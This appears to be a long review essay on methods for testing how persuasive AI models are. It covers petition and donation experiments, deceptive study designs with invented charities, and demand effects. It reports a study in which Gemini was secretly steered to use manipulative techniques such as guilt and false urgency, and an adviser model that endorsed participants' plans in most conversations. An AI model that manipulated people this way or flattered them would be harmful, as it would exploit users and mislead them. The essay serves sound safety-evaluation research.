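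An evaluator who measures behaviour therefore still has to choose which behaviour to measure. The AI clearly affected signing and where the charity money went, neither of which cost participants anything, but it had only modest effects on how much of their own money and effort they gave. The result for clicking is also fragile, because it is not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded.

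The effect on donations may have been small because the AI's instructions were about the petition and any extra giving was a side effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues later had an AI ask for donations directly, in the trial against professional fundraisers, it raised an extra 21.3p out of £1.

Survey answers moved in the same direction as behaviour. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organisation by 0.18. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, so effects on different scales can be compared. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 points, so this rise is at least 0.39 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on support for the petition.

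This is surprising if the main worry about surveys is that people say they will do more than they actually do. Here the survey answers alone would have understated the AI's influence. One reason may be that the AI spent several minutes asking people to sign, whereas the control group talked about something else. A person can agree to a request like that without thinking any better of the cause.

### Which conversations worked best

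The AI affected both support and signing, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the same conversations were most effective at changing both.

In the first experiment, the correlation between a conversation's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was .05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was .18 across the eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The researchers preregistered the second analysis, but the first was exploratory.

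All eight strategies in the second experiment increased signing. The table shows the three with the largest effects and the one with the smallest.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| All strategies combined | Choose freely among the other seven during the chat | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Help the participant plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
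| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause | +16.2 pp |

The results for the other four strategies fell between those in the last two rows. These strategies were to stir emotion, describe the participant as someone who acts on their values, get them to imagine regretting inaction, and explain what one person's action can achieve.

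Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. The first experiment had a similar but weaker pattern. Information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but their effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points.

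A campaigner who picked the information strategy because it did well on an attitude scale would gain about 162 signatures for every 1,000 people who chatted with the AI, almost a third fewer than the 237 from the combined strategy. A safety tester who made the same choice would underestimate how many people the model could get to act, even if the tester then counted real signatures.

Participants also rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Versions of the chat from which people reported learning more had larger effects on support for the petition, with correlations of .87 in the first experiment and .85 in the second. For effects on signing, the correlations were −.15 and −.16. These figures compare versions of the chat with one another, as O'Keefe asks researchers to do when they use ratings to choose messages. The learning ratings strongly predicted which versions changed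 attitudes but did not predict which ones produced signatures.

### How much a correlation near zero proves

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of attitudes may be misleading about behaviour, but their correlations alone are too imprecise to establish this. A correlation of .05 across 15 data points has a 95% interval of about −.47 to .55, and a correlation of .18 across eight has an interval of about −.60 to .79. The second experiment alone is therefore compatible with attitudes being either a good or a bad guide to which strategy gets people to sign.

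When the two experiments are combined, the correlation between attitudes and signing is about .09, with an interval from about −.37 to .51. A very close match is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still plausible.

Chance also affects the estimates behind the correlation. Each of the 15 combinations in the first experiment had roughly 430 participants, few enough for chance to shift the share who signed by about two percentage points. If the combinations truly had nearly equal effects on signing, most of the differences between them would be due to chance and wouldn't be expected to correlate with anything. The similar results for information and random instructions suggest that this may have happened.

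This objection applies less to the second experiment. The strategies' effects on signing covered a fairly narrow range, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, but differed by more than chance would explain (p = .002). The test statistic was 22.4, and chance alone would give about 7, so roughly two-thirds of the variation in the estimated effects was real (1 − 7/22.4 = 0.69). The remaining noise would reduce a perfect correlation to about .83 (the square root of 0.69) and would hardly affect a weak one. The second experiment's main weakness is that it had only eight strategies.

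The results on learning are stronger evidence that attitudes and signing respond to different things. In the first experiment, the interval for the correlation between learning and attitude change runs from about .64 to .96, and the interval for learning and signing runs from about −.61 to .39, so the intervals don't overlap. They do overlap in the second experiment, which has fewer data points. However, learning and attitudes are both measured by survey answers, and a conversation that left people in a good mood might raise both.

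These experiments are also limited because every persuasive model had the same goal, getting a signature, and several strategies were techniques for getting people to act. It isn't surprising that helping someone plan when to sign a petition leaves their opinion of it unchanged. Models asked to change opinions might have used the same techniques differently.

The experiments provide less evidence about how to compare models, which is what a developer usually wants to do. The second experiment's results were broadly consistent across its four models, so there was little difference between them to measure in either attitudes or signatures. Attitudes could still be a good guide to whether a much stronger model is more persuasive, even if they are a poor guide to which instructions work best.

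### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain their results using political scientists' distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. A campaign persuades people when it changes their minds, and mobilises supporters when it gets them to act. In an exploratory analysis, the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among people who had.

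Part of the explanation is where each group starts. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale has changed their mind a good deal, but they are still only neutral and have little reason to sign. Someone who starts at 6 may need only a reminder and a link to sign, though they can barely move up the scale. The researchers checked whether the AI had strengthened supporters' views by more than the scale could record, and concluded that this didn't account for the difference between attitudes and behaviour.

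The following invented numbers show how two conversations can change places.

| Invented data | Facts about the issue | Help with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support among supporters | 0 | 0 |
| Change in support among everyone else | +0.6 points | 0 |
| Extra signatures per 100 supporters | 15 | 30 |
| Extra signatures per 100 other people | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the AI talks to 600 supporters and 400 other people. Presenting facts raises average support by 0.24 points and brings in 102 extra signatures. Planning doesn't change anyone's opinion but brings in 180 extra signatures. If the AI talks to 100 supporters and 900 other people, facts bring in 42 and planning brings in 30. Which conversation brings in more signatures therefore depends on who is in the study, so a behavioural test with the wrong mix of people could pick the wrong conversation.

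The distinction matters for deciding whom persuasive AI might endanger. A study that measures attitude change will find most of it among people who disagree with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that political influence may be most concerning among people who already agree but haven't acted. An attitude scale could almost entirely miss the AI's effect on them.

The weak result for information is consistent with research on behaviour change in other areas. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, brought together meta-analyses from several disciplines and ranked intervention targets by their effect on behaviour. Interventions aimed at knowledge had the least effect, followed by those aimed at general skills and general attitudes.

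Facts can still get people to act. Information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, and in the trial against professional fundraisers, an AI instructed to give facts about what a donation achieves easily beat them. A fact about how many children live in poverty may affect someone deciding what to do with a bonus quite differently from a fact about what 50p would buy for one of those children.

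### Convincing advice that didn't change donations

A smaller experiment found high ratings but no detectable change in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them how they would split the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, about a quarter of them human advisers. The researchers told participants that the study involved no deception and promised to divide the prize as the winner had chosen.

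| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the advice? | 5.01 | 3.45 | |
| How trustworthy was the adviser? (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
| How much did the advice change your mind? | 2.92 | 2.43 | |
| Average donation out of £97 | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

Participants thought the AI's advice was much more convincing and had changed their minds slightly more. But average donations didn't differ significantly between any two groups, and the group that received the AI's advice gave the least.

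People who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less than people who got no advice, and the published statistics imply a 95% interval from about £10.30 less to £1.10 more. This null result therefore rules out an increase close to the one in the trial against fundraisers, where the AI raised an extra 21% of the money available, which would be about £20 here. It doesn't rule out a decrease of £10, which would be a third of what people gave without advice.

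Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their results were 2.4 times as likely if AI advice made no difference as under the alternative they specified, which is weak evidence that it made none. The Bayes factor comparing AI with human advisers was 5.2, which is moderate evidence that the two had the same effect.

Before the chat, advised participants said how much they were thinking of giving, and this first figure predicted the final one very well. Adjusting for it nearly halves the uncertainty about the difference between AI and human advice, and Maier and colleagues still found no significant difference. But participants without an adviser didn't name a first figure. Those who named one may have felt committed to it, which would have made any adviser less influential.

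The prize was real money, but each person was unlikely to win it. If there was a single £97 prize for the roughly 420 people who made a decision, each entry was worth about 23p on average, and someone who promised half of the prize gave up only about 11p in expected winnings. People may be more willing to give away £97 they will probably never receive than £1 they already have. This applies equally to every group, so it wouldn't by itself hide an effect of advice, but it makes the choice less like giving up money.

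The AI was told that a user would ask for advice about the donation and that it should stay on topic. Most importantly, it was not told to persuade, so it had no reason to push donations up or down. The human advisers received similar instructions.

The AI mostly went along with what people already wanted to do. It explicitly or implicitly endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged a plan. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Asking the model for its own opinion would therefore have poorly predicted the advice it gave people.

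Advice can also change individual decisions without changing the average, as when one person is persuaded to give £20 more and another £20 less. Maier and colleagues therefore looked at how far each person moved from their first figure in either direction. None of the adviser behaviours they coded, such as stating facts about the charity or giving reasons, clearly predicted larger changes.

The thoroughness of the AI's advice seems to explain better than flattery why people found it so convincing. Among people advised by the AI, those who found it more sycophantic didn't rate its advice as significantly more convincing (r = .11). But the AI wrote 525 words per conversation, while human advisers wrote about 65, and it was much more likely to give facts and justify its recommendations. Participants may have called the advice convincing because it was well argued, even when it amounted to telling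 them that their plan was fine.

The experiment is good evidence that people can rate a model as convincing when it hasn't changed what they do. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because the highest-rated adviser wasn't trying to change what people did. In the trial that compared an AI with fundraisers, both were trying to do so, and the AI did better on both ratings and donations.

### Older evidence that messages rank alike

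Decades of research on messages written by people suggest that attitudes are a better guide to behaviour than the petition experiments imply. Communication researchers often compare two versions of a message, such as one that tells a story and one that doesn't. In 2013, O'Keefe found that the average difference between such versions was about the same whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. O'Keefe and Hoeken relied on that result to treat the three outcomes as interchangeable in their 2021 review, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*.

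Average effects can be equal across outcomes even when different messages do better on each outcome. For example, stories could beat statistics on attitudes in half of the studies and on behaviour in the other half. To address this, O'Keefe compared outcomes within the same studies in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*. Tappin and Hewitt (2024) give the counts in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*. The message that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%). The same was true of intentions and behaviour in 102 of 109 comparisons (94%).

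If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, agreement in 82% of cases corresponds to a correlation of about .84. That is well above the upper limit of .55 in the first petition experiment and slightly above the upper limit of .79 in the second.

Some of the agreement that O'Keefe found may be due to chance. When a study measures attitudes and behaviour in the same people, both measures depend on who happened to end up in each group. If chance puts more sympathetic people in the group that reads the story, the story will look more effective on both measures even if it affects neither. This is a serious possibility because the true differences are usually small. Across 1,149 studies of 30 ways to vary a message, O'Keefe and Hoeken found a typical average difference equivalent to a correlation of only about .10. They also found that the version that did better on average did not reliably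 do better the next time.

The same kind of luck should have raised the correlations in the petition experiments, although the researchers reduced its effect by adjusting for people's initial support. The near-zero correlations are therefore somewhat stronger evidence than their wide intervals suggest.

The two bodies of evidence may also differ because they compare different things. The studies in O'Keefe's reviews mostly compare different ways of arguing for something. The petition experiments compared arguments with other techniques, such as planning and pledging, which can work on people who are already convinced. Attitudes could therefore be a good guide to which of two arguments will get more people to act, but not to whether an argument will work better than planning. Nobody has yet tested this directly with AI.

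Before reaching the form, participants in the petition experiments said whether they wished to sign, which is close to stating an intention. Given the high figure for intentions, researchers could also test whether these answers rank the eight strategies in the same order as completed signatures. If they do, asking about a specific action might replace measuring it in many comparisons, although asking about support for the cause can't.

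A survey doesn't have to predict real behavior very accurately to be useful. Tappin and Hewitt, who later worked on the petition experiments, calculated when a vaccination campaign should pay for a survey to choose between messages. This depends partly on the correlation between messages' effects in the survey and in the real campaign. From the few relevant studies, they guessed a correlation of .50 and also considered values from .10 to .90. Under their best guesses, testing messages first was probably worth the cost for a typical campaign with a budget of $105,000. In one illustration, a $2,675 test that found a 10% better message would lead to about 1,500 extra vaccinations.

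Their guess of .50 lies within the intervals from both petition experiments. The new results therefore don't refute it, but they cast doubt on whether the correlation in AI conversations is as high as O'Keefe's data imply. If the true correlation is zero, the campaign would do just as well to pick a message at random and spend the money on reaching more people.

### Where words and deeds agree

The table sorts the comparisons by whether self-reports and behaviour agreed on level (whether persuasion happened at all) or on ranking. It includes the charity appeals that Caffier and colleagues tested.

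| Comparison | Self-reports | Behaviour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions: AI or neutral chat | Support rose | Signing rose | Level |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, fundraising: AI or professionals | AI rated higher | AI raised more | Ranking |
| Caffier and colleagues: AI or human appeals | AI rated slightly higher | AI raised slightly more | Ranking |
| O'Keefe's 2021 review: pairs of messages | Better message on attitudes | Same message better in 49 of 60 comparisons | Ranking, usually |
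| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions: one strategy or another | Issue information among the best | Issue information the worst | No agreement on ranking |
| Maier and colleagues: AI, human or no advice | AI much more convincing | No detectable difference | Neither |

Self-reports and behavior agree when AI is compared with human persuaders, which is encouraging but not very informative. With only two persuaders to compare, two unrelated measures would rank the same one first half of the time, and would do so in two experiments in a row a quarter of the time. The petition experiments allow a harder test because they compare 15 combinations and eight strategies, and self-reports failed that test.

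Self-reports seem most likely to mislead when a persuader can succeed on one measure without trying to succeed on the other. In the petition experiments, some techniques got supporters to sign without changing what they thought. In the advice experiment, the AI impressed people without trying to change what they did. Scams may work this way too, since a scammer who gets a payment by creating urgency doesn't need to change the victim's opinions or be remembered as convincing.

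## When the money is not real: deception in persuasion tests

Researchers can't defraud people to find out how good an AI is at fraud, so some lead participants to believe they are donating, investing or spending money when they are not. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in an experiment published in March 2026. It had 10,101 participants in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

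### What the researchers made up

Each participant gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale and then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with arguments for one side. They then gave their opinion again and made a choice about money. The researchers used two versions of the model, both with a hidden goal. They gave the explicitly steered version a list of manipulative techniques to use, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and told the other version not to deceive anyone or make up facts.

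The policy task covered national issues, such as whether the UK government should spend money on high-speed rail rather than local transport. The researchers told participants they were working with local civic non-profits, and asked them whether they would sign a petition and whether they would donate any of a guaranteed bonus of £3 (or its equivalent elsewhere). Supporters of high-speed rail could give to Transit Forward, and opponents could give to Local Transit First. The researchers had invented both groups. They barred participants from leaving the browser window, which stopped them from looking the groups up on the same device.

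In the finance task, participants thought they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, and the AI argued for one of the two. After choosing a strategy, they received an extra £1, which they could keep or stake on that strategy. A "Historical Market Replay" would supposedly run the strategy on past market data. The stake would double if the investment grew by more than 5%, halve if it fell by more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. The funds were fictional, and the researchers never ran a replay.

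In the health task, participants thought they were testing an AI health platform. They compared two made-up supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger but riskier than the other. They were then offered a trial of the one they preferred in exchange for some or all of their bonus. A fifth of the bonus would buy three days' supply, and all of it would buy seven.

Akbulut and colleagues don't state what they paid participants in the end. They call the donations "ostensible" and write that someone who gave away 40% of their bonus was "under the impression" that they would keep the other 60%. This suggests that everyone received the full bonus, in which case no donation or purchase changed anyone's pay. Participants' pay in the finance task is less clear, because the replay meant to determine their winnings never took place.

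Even for participants who believed everything, the three choices were quite different. A donor expected to lose money, a buyer expected a supplement in return, and someone who staked the extra £1 hoped to come out ahead. The stake could be a very good bet. According to the fund descriptions in the UK and US versions, a participant who put £900 of the imaginary £1,000 in the stable fund would gain about 9.7% in a good year and lose about 4.3% in a bad one, so they would either double their pound or get it back.

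### Larger effects on beliefs than on money

The table compares the explicitly steered model with the cards. The results pool participants from India, the UK and the US, although those in India often responded differently from the others.

| Outcome | Cards | Steered AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 33.6% | 40.3% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
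| Policy: donated | 12.1% | 14.7% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 16.8% | 49.1% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52.1% | 62.3% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: changed sides | 46.3% | 55.1% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 9.7% | 11.0% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Each belief measure includes only the participants who started on a particular side. To count as strengthened, a belief had to move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started with 60% of their money in the promoted fund had to reach at least 80%.

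The donation figures include everyone, so they aren't directly comparable with the belief figures. Combining the two belief measures in the policy task gives a fairer comparison. About 53% of people who talked to the steered AI moved far enough towards its position to count, compared with 40% of those who read the cards, a gain of 13 percentage points. Donating rose by only 2.6 points, which could be chance. In finance, the AI clearly strengthened more people's beliefs and increased staking. In health, it got more people to change sides but had no detectable effect on purchases.

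The small effects in health may be partly due to the cards. Among people who began on the other side, 46% switched after reading the health cards, compared with 35% for finance and 31% for policy. The health cards looked like reviews from focus group members, which Akbulut and colleagues suspect people found more appealing than the analysts' views and summarised search results on the other cards.

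Manipulative techniques didn't seem to raise more money. In the policy task, 30.3% of the steered model's replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% for the other version. But the share of people who donated was almost the same, at 14.7% with the steered model and 14.6% with the other. Participants were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

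Participants also rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. The steered version scored 4.36 for being knowledgeable in policy, 4.21 in finance and 3.32 in health. Its scores for being helpful were 4.24, 4.06 and 3.16. The ratings were lowest in health, where the AI had the least effect, but they were as high in policy as in finance, even though the effect on beliefs was much larger in finance. The three subjects involved different tasks and participants, so ratings might still work for comparing two models on the same task. In all three subjects, the steered version scored higher for knowledge than the other version and changed more people's beliefs. However, the difference in scores was tiny in policy, and three comparisons are too few to prove much.

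### Which cause received the donation

Participants could donate only to a group on the side they ended up supporting. Someone who still opposed high-speed rail after talking to an AI promoting it could donate only to the group campaigning against it. The total number of donations is therefore a poor measure of whether the AI persuaded people.

Suppose 100 people read the cards and split evenly between the two sides. If a fifth of each side donates, each cause receives 10 donations. Another 100 people talk to an AI, after which 70 of them are on its side, and again a fifth of each side donates. The AI's cause now receives 14 donations and the opposing cause receives 6. The AI has moved money towards its cause, but the total is still 20, so counting all donations would show no effect. Counting all donations could also show an effect when nobody had changed their mind, if a lively conversation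 got people on both sides to care more.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the donation inconsistently. They say it matches the participant's final belief when they explain the task, but the model's goal when they define their measures. Their published counts cover all 3,603 people in the policy task and don't separate the donations by side. If the counts include donations to both sides, the odds ratio of 1.25 shows how far the AI got people to act on whatever they ended up believing. It is then a better measure of what political campaigns call mobilisation than of persuasion. In that case, the small increase in donations isn't good evidence that people are more reluctant to give money than to change their opinions.

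The other two tasks have the same problem. Participants staked the extra £1 on their own strategy and paid for the supplement they preferred, even if they had rejected the AI's advice. The solution would be to report how many people in each group gave money to the side the AI or the cards had promoted.

### When participants see through the story

People face the same decision with a fictional payment as with a real one only if they believe that donating £1 will cost them £1. If they don't believe it, they are only telling the researchers what they would do with real money, and the payment was meant to avoid such hypothetical answers.

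Disbelief can lower or raise donations. A participant who suspects that the non-profit doesn't exist has no reason to give it anything. *To deceive or not to deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008) cites an earlier dictator game experiment in which people who doubted that they had a real partner gave less. But a participant who suspects that they will receive the full bonus whatever they choose can look generous without giving up any money.

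If people are equally suspicious after the AI and the cards, the treatment effect may only shrink. Suppose that, among people who believe the story, 15% donate after reading the cards and 18% after talking to the AI, and that nobody else donates. If a fifth of each group is suspicious, the observed figures are 12% and 14.4%, so a 3-point effect is measured as 2.4 points.

A bigger problem is that the persuasion itself may make people suspicious. A chatbot that argues for one side before a request for money may seem more like a set-up than a stack of cards does. If the chatbot left 30% of people suspicious and the cards left only 10%, the same example would give 12.6% for the chatbot and 13.5% for the cards. The chatbot would appear to reduce donations even though it increased them among people who believed the story.

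Akbulut and colleagues' published survey questions don't ask whether participants believed in the non-profits or expected to lose any of their bonus, so we can't tell how large this problem was. *The emergence of hyper-altruistic behaviour in conflictual situations* (2014) gives some reassurance. It reports an online experiment in which participants made choices that secretly had no effect on their bonuses. When the researcher asked them to explain their choices, none of their answers suggested that they knew. But people can have doubts without mentioning them, especially when nobody asks whether they believed the instructions.

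### The dispute over deceiving participants

Most experimental economists would reject a study like this because its recipients were fictional. Their journals informally ban explicit deception, and *Experimental Economics’ Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (2015) notes that these journals almost never publish papers that use it. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001) list paying people according to their performance and refusing to deceive them among four practices that distinguish economics experiments from those in related areas of psychology. These two practices are linked because a payment affects people's choices only if they trust the researchers to make it. Akbulut and colleagues adopted the economists' idea of an incentive-compatible choice but not the ban on deception that makes participants trust it.

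Part of the case for the ban is that it protects other researchers. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) argues that deception could spread distrust among online workers, who are a resource shared by researchers around the world. Honest researchers can't easily set themselves apart, because a worker may know only their username. The paper also warns that lying about money could come close to fraud or amount to it.

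Psychologists accept deception more readily, provided the benefits justify it and the researchers tell participants afterwards. *Deception by researchers is necessary and not necessarily evil* (2001), a reply to Hertwig and Ortmann, argues that research into people's secrets often requires deception because people otherwise present themselves in a good light. Persuasion researchers can make a similar argument. People who know a study is testing whether an AI can talk them out of their bonus may well be more reluctant to give it up than they would be elsewhere.

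The evidence on whether deception spoils later experiments is mixed. *Deception in experiments* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2002) reviewed psychology research and concluded that people who have been deceived themselves are likely to become suspicious. It found surprisingly few studies of people who had only learned about deception second-hand, for example on a psychology course.

Jamison and colleagues tested the question directly with 261 people, mostly students, at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants played a game in which one person sends money to a partner and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers told everyone that their partner was human, but for about half of them it was a computer program imitating earlier players. These participants learned the truth at the end. About three weeks later, a different researcher invited all 261 to a new experiment.

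Of the participants the researchers had deceived, 51% came back, compared with 58% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was larger among women: 43% of deceived women came back, compared with 66% of other women, and this difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Deceived men were, if anything, more likely to return than other men. Deception could therefore change who takes part in later studies, even if it doesn't change how anyone behaves.

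Jamison and colleagues expected the deceived participants to give less in a dictator game because they would doubt that the recipient was real. But the deceived participants kept an average of $14.92 out of $20, and the others kept $14.58. In a series of choices between gambles, 14% of the deceived group contradicted themselves, compared with 3% of the others. The deceived group may have taken the task less seriously, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

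A later project found even less reason to worry about deception. Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online participant pools and, without deceiving them, had them play games involving money. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* reports that people who had been deceived in earlier studies were no more suspicious than others, and that suspicious people played much like everyone else. The data favoured suspicion having no effect on behaviour by more than 30 to 1.

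These results weaken the claim that one deceptive study ruins a pool of participants for everyone else, but they don't show that people will believe a particular cover story. Krasnow and colleagues didn't give participants anything false to detect, whereas an unfamiliar non-profit that asks for money straight after a one-sided chat may well arouse suspicion. Krasnow and colleagues also relied on participants' own reports of past deception, while Jamison and colleagues decided at random whom to deceive.

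Safety testing could also put more strain on a participant pool than a single experiment does, because developers repeat their tests on new models. Everyone who completes Google DeepMind's study learns in the debriefing that the recipient was fictional. The company also announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that it was publishing all the materials needed to run the studies. This helps other researchers check and repeat its work, but it also makes the names of the invented groups public. People who have taken part once may be more doubtful the next time a chatbot study asks them for money, even if that study really passes donations on to Save the Children.

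### Hiding what the AI wants

Many persuasion studies also conceal the AI's aim, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their petition experiments. Economists generally regard leaving something out as less serious than lying. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) describes surveys in which both researchers and participants judged omissions more acceptable than explicit deception. Telling people they are testing a health platform goes further than omission, because it gives them a false reason for the conversation.

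Concealment makes a test more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others rarely announce it, but it may be less necessary than it seems. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful, and Claude still lowered their accuracy when it argued for wrong answers. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the chatbot's influence only a little.

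Researchers could tell everyone in advance that the AI may try to influence them, perhaps against their interests. Medical trials do something similar with placebos. The World Bank's *(Mis)Leading from Behind (the Scene)* points out that patients know their chance of receiving the treatment, so giving some of them a placebo doesn't deceive them. A warning would probably reduce the AI's effect somewhat, but researchers could still measure the difference between the groups if the control group received the same warning.

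### Saying that the AI is human

Some researchers also mislead participants about whether their partner is a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant. An AI model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade participants of the opposite of their initial view.

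People argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI, and they were more persuaded. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it couldn't truly hold an opinion. Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in arguing with it, which made them more open to its side. The experiments are good evidence that the label matters, because the replies came from the same source in both groups. They are weaker evidence about why, since the researchers didn't randomly assign people to argue more or less.

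An AI's persuasiveness therefore depends partly on what people think it is. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders, they didn't tell participants which one they were talking to. An openly labelled chatbot might have done even better. A developer should choose the label to suit the danger it is studying. People know that a shopping assistant is an AI, but an AI running a romance scam would pose as a person. Tomaino's topics were also fairly trivial, and people may argue more with an AI that asks for their savings.

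The evidence of side effects is most direct for this lie, because Jamison and colleagues also deceived people about whether their partner was human. They point out that a technique suggested by the economist Nicholas Bardsley could sometimes avoid the lie. Participants go through several situations, knowing that only one is real but not which one. They should treat each as real, because their choice will have no consequences if it isn't. Some participants could then respond to a computer as if it were a person without having been lied to.

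### Testing harm without lying about it

The main ethical reason Akbulut and colleagues give for inventing the outcomes is that causing participants real harm would be unjustifiable. This argument is strong for the health task, where one of the fictional supplements was a new compound with unknown side effects. It would be indefensible to have an AI manipulate people into wanting a real product like that and then give it to them.

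The argument is much weaker in finance. A UK participant could have lost at most 50p, out of money the researchers had just given them. The researchers could have hidden the names of two real index funds, replayed a random period of past prices and paid out the result. This would have made the choice real and cost at most an extra £1 per person.

The policy task falls somewhere in between. A £3 donation does little harm, but an AI company might reasonably hesitate to use its own model to raise money for political campaigns. Since the experiment randomly assigned people to persuasion for or against each policy, the effects on real campaigns would have largely cancelled out. The researchers could also have let people take back their donations after the debriefing. This would have withheld information from participants, but it wouldn't have been a lie as long as nobody had told them that donations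 were final. It would work less well once participants came to expect it.

Real organisations are harder to use than invented ones because people may already have opinions about them and their descriptions won't match as neatly. *Trust and Time Preference* (2022) suggests a solution to a similar problem. Its experiment used deception to give people trusting or untrusting partners, but in a laboratory the researchers could have found real participants who behaved in those ways and then paired people with them. Persuasion researchers could likewise look for pairs of small, little-known groups that campaign on opposite sides of an issue.

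Researchers who can't afford large payments could carry out the choices of a few participants picked at random, as long as they tell everyone the odds. If they carried out one choice in ten, they could offer a £30 bonus for the same average cost as a guaranteed £3 one. The expected loss from giving everything away would be the same, but each participant would have to decide what to do with £30. Experimenters often do something like this within a single session. In their second experiment, Jamison and colleagues had people play three games and then drew one at random to determine their pay.

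Fictional stakes also don't remove every harm. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always harms people, even when it doesn't change their decisions. By that standard, if the AI frightened a participant into supporting a policy, it harmed them even if they kept their whole bonus. The cover story also deceived them. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation when more is at stake, such as in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Inventing a charity wouldn't help much there, because the possible harm is to the beliefs themselves.

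When researchers do lie, they rely on the debriefing to correct what participants were told. University of Oxford rules require them to explain why they used deception and to let participants withdraw. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood. But online participants can close the browser before they reach the debriefing. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* warns that those who do may never learn the truth or get the chance to withdraw their data, and finds little sign that online researchers guard against this. Someone who left the health task halfway through could go on believing the AI's claims about a supplement that doesn't exist, unless the researchers contacted them afterwards.

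## Participants who give the answer they think is wanted

Even participants who fully believe the instructions, and whose money really does go to charity, may give because they think the researchers want them to. AI persuasion tests can easily produce this demand effect. In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a policy, typically spent 14 minutes chatting with someone who argued for it, and then answered the same questions again. Most people could guess what the researchers expected. Participants in the control group also answered twice, but their chat was about something unrelated, so they had little reason to think that anyone wanted their answers to go up.

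Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because the conversation that persuades people is also what gives the hypothesis away. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, split a measured treatment effect into three parts:

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the persuaded group − demand effect in the control group

If an AI really raises donations by 10p, and a wish to please the researchers adds 4p in the persuaded group and nothing in the control group, the study will measure a 14p increase. Comparing two persuasive models avoids this bias unless one makes the purpose of the study more obvious than the other.

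Wanting to please someone can be part of why persuasion works. Street fundraisers get some of their donations because people find it awkward to refuse, and an AI could get money the same way outside a study. Wanting to help the researchers is different, because that motive is absent in a real scam. The two motives are hard to separate in practice, since participants may think the chatbot speaks for the researchers.

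Control participants sometimes have some idea of what the study is about, which would make the bias smaller. Before the chat in the trial against professional fundraisers, everyone rated their support for Save the Children and their willingness to donate, so the control group could tell that the study involved donations. In the attitude experiments, people could take part several times, and someone who had already met a persuader might have recognised a neutral chat as the control.

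### What happens when researchers say what they expect

de Quidt and colleagues measured people's eagerness to please by provoking it. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, they used 11 standard tasks from economics, such as sharing money or choosing a risky investment. They told some participants that they expected people who saw the instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. In a stronger version, they said "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or by doing less.

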